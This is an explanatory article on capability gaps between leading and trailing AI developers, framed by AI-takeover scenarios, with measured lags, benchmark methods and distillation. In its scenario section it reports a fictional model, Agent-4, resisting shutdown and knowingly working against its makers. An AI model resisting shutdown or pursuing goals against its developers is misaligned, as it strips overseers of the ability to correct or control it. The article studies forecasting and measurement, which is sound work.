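# Capability gaps between leading and trailing AI developers in takeover scenarios

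## What a lead between AI developers is

The leading developer is the organisation that has the most capable AI system in the world at a given time, and every developer behind it is a trailing developer. Its lead is how far ahead it is of its nearest rival, which people usually give in months.

The size of the lead comes up mostly in writing about AI takeover, an outcome in which AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. Since 2025, forecasters have written detailed scenarios of how a takeover could happen or how people could avoid one, and in them they specify how many months separate the developers. That number affects whether the leader can pause to check that its systems are safe without being passed by a rival, whether other developers also have dangerous systems by the time one does, and whether one system or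 several end up in control.

### Misalignment, pauses and open weights

A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. A company could build one by accident because developers do not write an AI model's behaviour line by line. A model is a very large neural network, and training adjusts its parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine what it does. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company can write a document of goals and rules and train the model to follow it, but nobody can yet read the finished network and confirm that the training worked. The company only has evidence that the model behaved well in the situations it tested.

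A frontier pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown by the leading AI developer in building systems more capable than any that exist. Its main purpose would be to give the leader time to test, repair or replace its current systems. A pause by one developer does not stop the others, so the size of its lead limits how long it can pause and still be ahead.

Developers also differ in how they release their models. Most frontier companies keep their models closed, which means they hold the parameters on their own servers and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, or weights, so anyone with the hardware can run or modify it. A closed developer can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, but once weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points this out in its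 policy paper *2028* (2026).

An outcome is unipolar if one system or actor ends up in control, and multipolar if several do. Polarity doesn't determine whether the outcome is good, since several misaligned systems could divide the world between them and leave people with no say.

### Who is in the race

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the closed developers at or near the front, are American. So are xAI and Meta, which also build large models. These companies compete with one another, and a single release can change which one leads.

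"Foreign laboratories" in this literature means Chinese ones, chiefly Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Anthropic calls China the only country besides the United States with well-resourced, highly talented laboratories trying to reach the frontier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) excludes Europe, arguing that it has the money and talent to compete but has shown no serious interest in doing so.

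Open-weight developers are harder to place because they overlap with the other groups. The model table of Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, lists open-weight models that are Chinese (Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5) and American (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google DeepMind's Gemma 4). It also lists a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, that is available only through a programming interface. How far behind open models are is therefore a different question from how far behind China is, even though people often use one figure to answer both. The two answers may diverge further if Anthropic is right that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models to themselves.

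### The scenarios and their casts

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. They wrote it after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and offered it as a best guess about the future, with two alternative endings. The leader is a fictional American company called OpenBrain, and *AI 2027* puts the other companies 3 to 9 months behind it. China's leading company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind in the middle of 2026.

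Kokotajlo and several of his co-authors work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which published a variation on their scenario on its blog on 11 January 2026. In Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain still leads and DeepCent is still more than six months behind, but two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are each only one month behind OpenBrain going into 2027. Veld added them because a few companies were competing for the lead in the real world at the start of 2026.

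Veld also has OpenBrain's model Agent-4 resist being shut down. In one ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain finds that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. Because Veld changed this and some smaller assumptions along with the lead, a reader can't attribute the differences between the two stories to the narrower lead alone. Veld calls Agent-4 "adversarially misaligned", a stronger term than "misaligned". It means that the system has settled on long-term goals that conflict with its makers' and knows that it has to work against them to achieve those goals.

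On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland, Dean, Ryan Greenblatt and Brendan Halstead. It is a recommendation, and its main characters are the American and Chinese governments, which delay superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that real companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training the models under rules that both governments enforce.

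The distances in all of these are assumptions. They come from people who follow the field closely, but nobody measured OpenBrain.

### Months, points, chips and research speed

Measuring real developers runs into a problem straight away, which is that there are several units and they don't agree with each other.

People most often measure a lead in months, but the figure depends on the test they choose. Epoch AI mainly uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) into one score. On that index, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts them about seven months behind. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, argues in *Reading today's open-closed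 performance gap* (2026) that treating the gap as one distance hides which capabilities the models have.

The gap can also be stated in points on the index. Epoch AI gives the four-month gap as 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, in August 2025 and April 2026. Points don't convert into months at a fixed rate, partly because the frontier jumps when a developer releases a new model. The scores are also imprecise enough that Epoch's uncertainty ranges for the two models overlap.

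A lead can also be measured in computing power, or "compute", which researchers often count in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A large lead in compute doesn't always come with a higher capability score. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Grok 4 used roughly 86 times as much compute, yet Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher (148.2 against 147.4). Epoch labels the Grok estimate speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, Grok 4 would have used more than eight times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 made up for this partly because it came out more than six months later, when developers knew more about how to train models.

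The same mismatch appears between countries. Anthropic describes the American lead in compute as substantial, yet estimates that American models are only "at least several months" ahead in intelligence. It attributes the difference to Chinese laboratories getting around export controls on chips and training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). Anthropic has a stake in this, since it competes with those laboratories and its paper argues for tighter controls. But *AI 2027* makes a similar assumption, giving China about 12% of the world's AI computing power while placing DeepCent only six months behind.

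The last unit is research speed. Developers increasingly use AI to do AI research, and the research multiplier is how many times faster that research advances with AI help than it would with humans alone. *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, so it makes as much progress in one week as it would make in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for the time spent running experiments as well as the time spent thinking. It applies only to progress from better methods, which *AI 2027* estimates is about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding compute.

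A multiplier measures a developer's speed of progress, so comparing two developers' multipliers shows how fast the gap between them is changing, but not how large it is. Two developers that are one month apart will not stay one month apart for long if their multipliers are very different. In Veld's scenario, the measures of a lead conflict for Elaris Labs. It starts one month behind OpenBrain and has more compute, but it falls further behind because it keeps its models reasoning in text that people can read, which is less efficient.

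### Lag and catch-up time

Even when people agree on the test and measure the gap in months, "six months behind" can mean either that the leader was at the follower's current level six months ago (the lag) or that the follower will need six months to reach the leader's current level (the catch-up time). scaling01 calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps.

Suppose the leader scores 60 on some index and has been gaining 2 points a month, and the follower scores 50. The leader was at 50 five months ago, so the lag is five months. To work out the catch-up time you need to know how fast the follower will move, and the leader's history doesn't contain that. If the follower gains 1 point a month, it needs ten months to get to 60. If it gains 4 points a month, perhaps because copying is easier than inventing, it needs two and a half. With steady speeds the arithmetic is:

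lag = gap in points ÷ the leader's past speed

catch-up time = gap in points ÷ the follower's future speed

The lag and the catch-up time are equal only when the follower's future speed happens to match the leader's past speed. If the leader keeps moving, a follower that takes ten months to reach 60, the leader's level today, will be ten months behind when it gets there, because the leader was at 60 ten months earlier. So if the catch-up time is longer than today's lag, the follower is falling further behind.

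But if the leader stops at 60, the follower catches up after ten months. A leader considering a pause therefore needs to know the catch-up time. If it pauses only for the five-month lag, it will resume five months earlier than it needed to in the slow case, and in the fast case the follower will pass it halfway through the pause.

Published gaps are nearly always lags, because a lag can be calculated from old scores and release dates alone. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as the release date of the follower's model minus the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. By that definition, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because GPT-5.4 was the first closed model to score that high. The best closed model by then, Anthropic's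 Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long Z.ai would need to gain those 9 points.

scaling01 tried to estimate both quantities for Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026. The lag on the Epoch index came out at 4.4 to 5.3 months. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 asked when Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched on 7 April, and extended the trend lines. Moonshot's own line gets there on 23 December 2026, and the line for the best Chinese models overall on 7 March 2027. The post reports these as gaps of about 8.6 and 11 months.

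Those figures count from the launch of Mythos Preview in April, so they are forecasts of the lag when Chinese developers reach its level. The catch-up times, as defined here, count from Kimi K3's announcement and are a little over five months on Moonshot's line and nearly eight on the national one. The first is about the same as the corresponding lag, and the second is clearly longer. All of these dates are uncertain. Mythos Preview has no official score on the Epoch index, so scaling01 had to estimate one, and the uncertainty range for the national line runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. That range also depends on Chinese developers continuing to improve at their past pace.

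## How far apart AI developers are in 2026

Published estimates of the lag between leading and trailing AI developers for 2026 range from about two to eight months, depending on the follower, the benchmarks, and a few easily missed choices in the calculation.

### From test scores to months

Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6 was five months behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when it was released on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.6 in the table that Epoch AI published in May, above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. The next model in the table to set a record after GPT-5 was Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, 153 days before Kimi K2.6.

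On 28 May Kimi K2.6 still had the highest score of any open-weight model in the table, but its lag had grown from five months to 191 days, or a little over six months. A follower's lag grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better, and then it drops. Measuring only on release days therefore gives a smaller number than averaging over the whole period. The 3.4 months that yaroslavvb calculated for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is a release-day figure.

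Epoch calculated how far open-weight models lagged on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, then averaged the results. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch tested for significance by bootstrapping. It repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated every model's score each time. If the open-weight model beat an older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations, Epoch counted it as having caught up with that model.

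That test is generous, since a model that loses 90 of 100 recalculations still passes. It gives an average lag of four months. If Epoch had required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the average would have been six months. Four months is close to the shortest lag consistent with the data, so six is the better estimate.

### Why eight points comes to more than four months

Epoch's 8-point gap is the average daily difference between the best score overall and the best open-weight score, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 7 to 11. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem step by step before answering). An earlier estimate was about 15. At those speeds:

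8 ÷ 15 × 12 = 6.4 months

8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

Most of the difference from the four-month figure comes from the 5% rule. The conversion from points makes no allowance for near misses, so the fair comparison is with the strict six months. The remaining half month or so probably comes from treating the frontier as a straight line when it moves in jumps. The uncertainty is much larger than that, since converting the ends of the confidence interval the same way gives a range of 5.6 to 9.4 months.

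Epoch AI's previous study, from October 2025, had a headline figure of three months. The newer figure is four months, but the studies had different designs, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the gap grew. In the older study, Epoch drew one curve for the best closed models and one for the best open-weight models since 2023, and measured the time between them at each score that both had reached. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. It excluded scores that only closed models had reached, so it left out whatever gap was still open at the end.

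Points from different editions of the index aren't comparable either, because Epoch re-estimates the scores as it adds results. The older study reported a 7-point gap and described it as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which were about 6 points apart in that edition. In the May 2026 edition, the same two models are less than 3 points apart. An increase from 7 points to 8 therefore doesn't show that the gap widened.

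The gap also varied widely around this average. In the older study, DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

### Government tests of Chinese models

Two government bodies, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British AI Security Institute (AISI), also measure lags, and they run the models themselves.

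CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI borrows a technique from exam research called item response theory, in which the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. Model *i* has a capability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

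pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fits all the capabilities and difficulties at once to the record of which model solved which task. It gives equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

On the resulting scale, a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek means its odds of solving a typical task were about 14 times as high.

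DeepSeek's own results were very different, putting V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, so it couldn't have picked them based on how badly DeepSeek scored. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on the three mathematics benchmarks but fell well behind on PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote and keeps secret, in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. It scored 44% on PortBench, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

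CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release on 16 June. CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar on cyber tasks to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Those dates imply a lag of about six months overall and about four months on cyber tasks.

AISI published its own estimate for the same two models in the same month. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten that AISI had measured internally through most of 2025. The shorter end comes from 70 separate tasks that each test one skill, such as reverse engineering or cryptography. The longer end comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One test is a 32-step attack on a corporate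 network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

The lags for these two models, as each measurer's results imply them, are:

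| Measurement | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own results | about 2 months | 2 months at most |
| Artificial Analysis index, by yaroslavvb | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Single-skill cyber tasks, by AISI | 5 months | 4 months |
| Cyber overall, by CAISI | no lag given | about 4 months |
| All domains, by CAISI | about 8 months | about 6 months |
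| Simulated network attacks, by AISI | about 7 months or more | just under 7 months |

There is reason to be a little wary of CAISI's estimates, because it would be awkward for CAISI to find that Chinese developers had caught up. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, describes it as a key part of the effort to secure and advance American leadership in AI, and a White House plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. But CAISI and AISI independently matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to those of Opus 4.6, and CAISI's estimate of the gap in cyber skills is well below its estimate of the overall gap. These results aren't what you would expect if CAISI were inflating the gap.

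### Public and private benchmarks

The most serious dispute about these numbers is whether public benchmarks are reliable. When the questions are on the internet, a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident, or keep adjusting a model until its scores go up. Epoch acknowledges that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and lists this as a reason its estimate of a four-month gap may be too low.

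One analysis of 17 benchmarks estimated that open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public ones and roughly eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. If that's right, public benchmarks understate the lag by almost half.

An earlier private test supports this. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compared open and closed models in 2025 on WeirdML, a benchmark of strange machine-learning tasks. DeepSeek's R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came out four months after OpenAI's o1-preview but didn't match it on WeirdML. Many people had taken R1's release as proof that the gap had almost closed. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, neither a newer R1 nor the models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had matched it.

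I don't think secrecy can be the whole explanation, though, and CAISI's own results are the reason.

On CTF-Archive, a public collection of 285 hard hacking challenges, GLM-5.2 solved 39% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. Chinese models look level mostly on tests where every strong model scores above 90%, which leaves little room for a gap to show. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to measure all historical models with one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark is a product of its era. Private benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so some of the apparent effect of secrecy may come from difficulty.

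Other errors make the lag look too long. Some of the private tests aren't fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and that access could have raised closed models' scores. Also, people who run private benchmarks often won't send their questions to a Chinese developer's own service. They use a copy of the open model hosted by another company instead, and a faulty installation there can lower the model's score without anyone noticing.

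CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores, so bad hosting probably doesn't explain the eight-month gap it estimated. Small choices in testing can still affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks its tests slightly underestimate them as a result.

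The case that public benchmarks overstate the capabilities of open-weight models looks stronger than the case that private benchmarks understate them. A lag of six to eight months is therefore more believable than one of two to four months for the best open-weight models in the first half of 2026.

### From Kimi K3 to December

The measured gap between AI developers can depend heavily on the test, as it did for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The day after the model's announcement on 16 July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability,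 study shows* (2026) reported that its overall score was 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

Neither result measures a lag, because neither gives a date when the leaders were at Kimi K3's level. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary, unofficial ECI score was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. The model was good and arrived about when expected.

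On 16 October Epoch published a separate index for cyber skills, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best closed models had reached the same level six to seven months earlier. That gap is at the long end of AISI's July range. AISI had warned that its figures didn't predict whether open models would match the big jumps in cyber ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, so the gap may have widened. Epoch's result can't settle this, because it comes from a newer model and a different set of tests.

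By late November the gap looked wider. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, 47. It suggests that the lag could grow from the three to six months that Mozilla estimated in September to as much as nine, as chips and American models' outputs become harder to get. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* explains that Artificial Analysis had just rebuilt its index so that developers can't train on most of the test. Some of the 18-point gap may therefore come from the new questions.

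The latest estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December and the open-weight model Amazon Ergo 177 days behind.

In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) happened to forecast that the gap would close on that same day, by drawing a straight line through the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index. Dborin didn't take this forecast very seriously. When he repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks, the average lag was flat at just under five months for the whole period. The flat line has been more accurate than the falling one, though 93 days is still less than five months.

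### The American companies

Leads among the closed American developers are shorter and harder to measure. A model that takes first place on ECI keeps it for a median of about seven weeks. The lead passes between companies less often, because a company's new model sometimes replaces its own earlier one.

Recounting Epoch's May 2026 table by company gives a steadier picture:

- OpenAI took first place with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and kept it for 103 days.
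- Google DeepMind held it for 23 days with Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November.
- OpenAI took it back with GPT-5.2 on 11 December, replaced that with GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February, and stayed in front for 70 days.
- Google DeepMind had 14 days with Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 19 February.
- OpenAI returned on 5 March with GPT-5.4 Pro, followed it with GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, and was still first when Epoch's study ended on 28 May.

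In two of the six changes at the top, one OpenAI model replaced another. OpenAI led for 257 of the 294 days and Google DeepMind for the other 37. Anthropic never led, but it came within a point of the lead on 5 February, when it released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex.

In the same table, the best scores from Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 28 May were 156.6 and 156.2. OpenAI had first passed both scores on 5 March, 84 days earlier. Meta's Muse Spark, at 155.1, was 112 days behind. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind and Anthropic was therefore a little under three months, longer than the one month in Veld's scenario and just short of the three to nine months in *AI 2027*.

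These numbers are uncertain. Epoch's uncertainty range is 155.8 to 167.5 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 153.1 to 164.1 for Anthropic's best model, so the two could easily be level. The order of past models can also change. The June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was two points ahead of o3 in Epoch's October 2025 table, but half a point behind it in the May 2026 table.

### Models that outsiders can't test

All of these figures compare models that outsiders could test, by release date. Developers don't always release their best models, and Epoch gives this as a second reason why its estimate may be too short. It lists safety, commercial and competitive reasons for holding models back.

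Mythos Preview has no official ECI score, so it doesn't appear in the record of who led. CAISI did test it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview reached 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%, so OpenAI wasn't the leader in the spring of 2026, at least on that test.

The size of the error depends on how long each side keeps a finished model to itself:

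true lag = published lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

If the published lag is four months, and the leader holds its models for three months before release while the follower holds its models for one, the true lag is six months. If both hold their models for equally long, the published lag is accurate, and if the follower holds its models longer, the published lag overstates the true one.

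Outsiders rarely learn how long developers hold models before releasing them, but Epoch's tables date o3's publication to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, 117 days later. This is a rough guide to how far ahead OpenAI was, because the version it released may not have been the one it had announced. Moonshot, by comparison, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July.

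## How trailing developers catch up

The best Chinese models are roughly six to eight months behind the frontier, although their developers have far fewer chips than the leaders. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an opinion piece in Epoch AI's newsletter, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Followers stay this close partly because they don't have to rediscover everything the leader knows.

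### Research papers and new employees

A follower can move quickly with only a published method, which gives it an idea and some confidence that the idea works, but no finished model. After OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, several developers built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch roughly estimates 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1 and 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek's R1. A small academic team also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite having little public information.

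Release dates make catching up look faster than it is. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released o1, but *AI 2027* points out that OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months. OpenAI presumably had a model about as good as R1 a few months before o1 came out.

Unpublished knowledge spreads between companies when employees talk or change jobs. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's employees go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of OpenBrain's secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. This probably helps trailing American developers more than Chinese ones. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

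Chinese developers can learn from one another. Anonymous sources in AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* say that DeepSeek publishes a base model close to the frontier, and that the other labs close the remaining gap through post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and carry out tasks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that Chinese developers are much closer in capability to one another than to American developers. The anonymous account is hearsay, but it would help explain this pattern.

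Copying methods still takes time and compute. Even a follower that completely understood a new model on the day it came out would have to train its own, which might take three months, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently have to work out a lot for themselves. Leaders also read the followers' papers.

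### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can do it by sending the stronger model a very large number of questions and training on the answers.

Trailing developers most want the leading model's step-by-step reasoning, which Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes as the most expensive capability to build. They can also have the stronger model grade answers for use in training their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of doing this with Claude.

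That statement, from February, accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By October, as Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports, Anthropic was accusing seven, and its counts had risen a great deal:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, October report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million (May to July) |
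| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | accused, no count given in the press report |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | not accused | 3.4 million (June and July) |

OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that OpenAI had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked the core of the campaign to Moonshot, which has denied developing its models through distillation. The article also relays an unverified claim that Moonshot relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train Kimi K3.1 Pro.

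No one has independently published the logs behind these accusations, but there is separate evidence that the practice is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation has spread from universities into industry, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

It is much less clear how much of the gap distillation closes. Anthropic claims that Chinese advances depend on it "in significant part". In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, went further. Their report *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of the Chinese developers' strategy and claims that it significantly shortens their development times.

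Lambert disagreed with Anthropic in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his response in Interconnects to the February statement. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. That could meaningfully improve a model, since he and his colleagues used 20 billion tokens for one stage of training their model Olmo 3. But he didn't think distillation was a crucial factor, and he doubted that anyone could easily express its effect as a number of months.

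His main reason is that the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its own successes and failures. Another model's attempts can't substitute for its own, and producing them takes most of the computing. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), written at the AI company Zyphra, also argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards.

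In its newsletter, Epoch AI weakly guesses from several examples that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several times over, but not tenfold. In one example, small models learned from DeepSeek's R1. A model about a fifth of R1's size scored 92.8% on mathematics problems, against 97.3% for R1, but only 49.1% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, against 71.5% for R1. Distillation therefore works very well for some narrow skills and less well for broad ability. If it cut the compute needed by a factor of four, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could do about as well as one with two-fifths that didn't use distillation.

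A distilled model can surpass its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet at one point outperformed the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert thinks that training on Opus's outputs had much to do with it. In April 2026 the White House claimed that secretly distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026) argues in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

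Leading developers can make distillation harder. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports Anthropic's claim that new defences had cut the extraction of Claude's reasoning by 90–99%. Z.ai tried to get cyber skills from Claude Fable 5, but gave up because the safeguards were too effective and switched to older or less protected models. A trailing developer that has to learn from an older model starts further behind.

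These defences would be a good test of how much distillation matters if every frontier company had similar ones, because Chinese progress should slow if it matters a lot. They aren't a good test now, because the Chinese laboratories reportedly switched to OpenAI's models.

### The falling cost of a given capability

Copying, distillation and followers' own discoveries all reduce the compute needed to reach a capability level that another developer has already reached. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, estimated how fast the required compute falls.

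The estimate uses models released between March 2023 and September 2025, with their scores on the Artificial Analysis index and Epoch's figures for their training compute. For each score level (at least 5, at least 10, and so on), MIRI found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute over time. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. The median across levels is 16-fold a year, and an average that gives more weight to the better-supported levels is about 60-fold. MIRI's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

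That interval is wide because each line is based on at most eight models, and the slopes in the main analysis range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The 30,000-fold slope comes from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using a great deal of compute, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with much less. A reader suggested that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B accounted for the whole result. In reply, the full version of MIRI's post reports that without them, the average falls to 44-fold and the median stays at 16-fold. Newer models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

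Epoch's figures are lower. An earlier study of 2012–2023 found a fall of about 3-fold a year, but counted only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold for all training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses the Epoch index, also got a median of about 10 with the same line-fitting method in an appendix, but its researchers thought the method unreliable.

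MIRI's and Epoch's estimates overlap a lot, but they partly measure different things. Frontier progress is how much further the leader can get with the same compute as its methods improve. Catch-up progress is how much less compute a follower needs to match existing capabilities, including through help from the leader's models. Catch-up progress should be faster because the leader has no better model to distil.

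These rates can be turned into a time. If a follower has a fixed fraction of the leader's compute, then

months until it can afford to match a model = 12 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly fall)

For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, this gives:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Months to match |
|---|---|
| 3-fold (older estimate, pre-training only) | 25 |
| 10-fold (Epoch's best guess) | 12 |
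| 16-fold (MIRI's median) | 10 |
| 20-fold (MIRI's overall guess) | 9 |
| 60-fold (MIRI's weighted average) | 7 |

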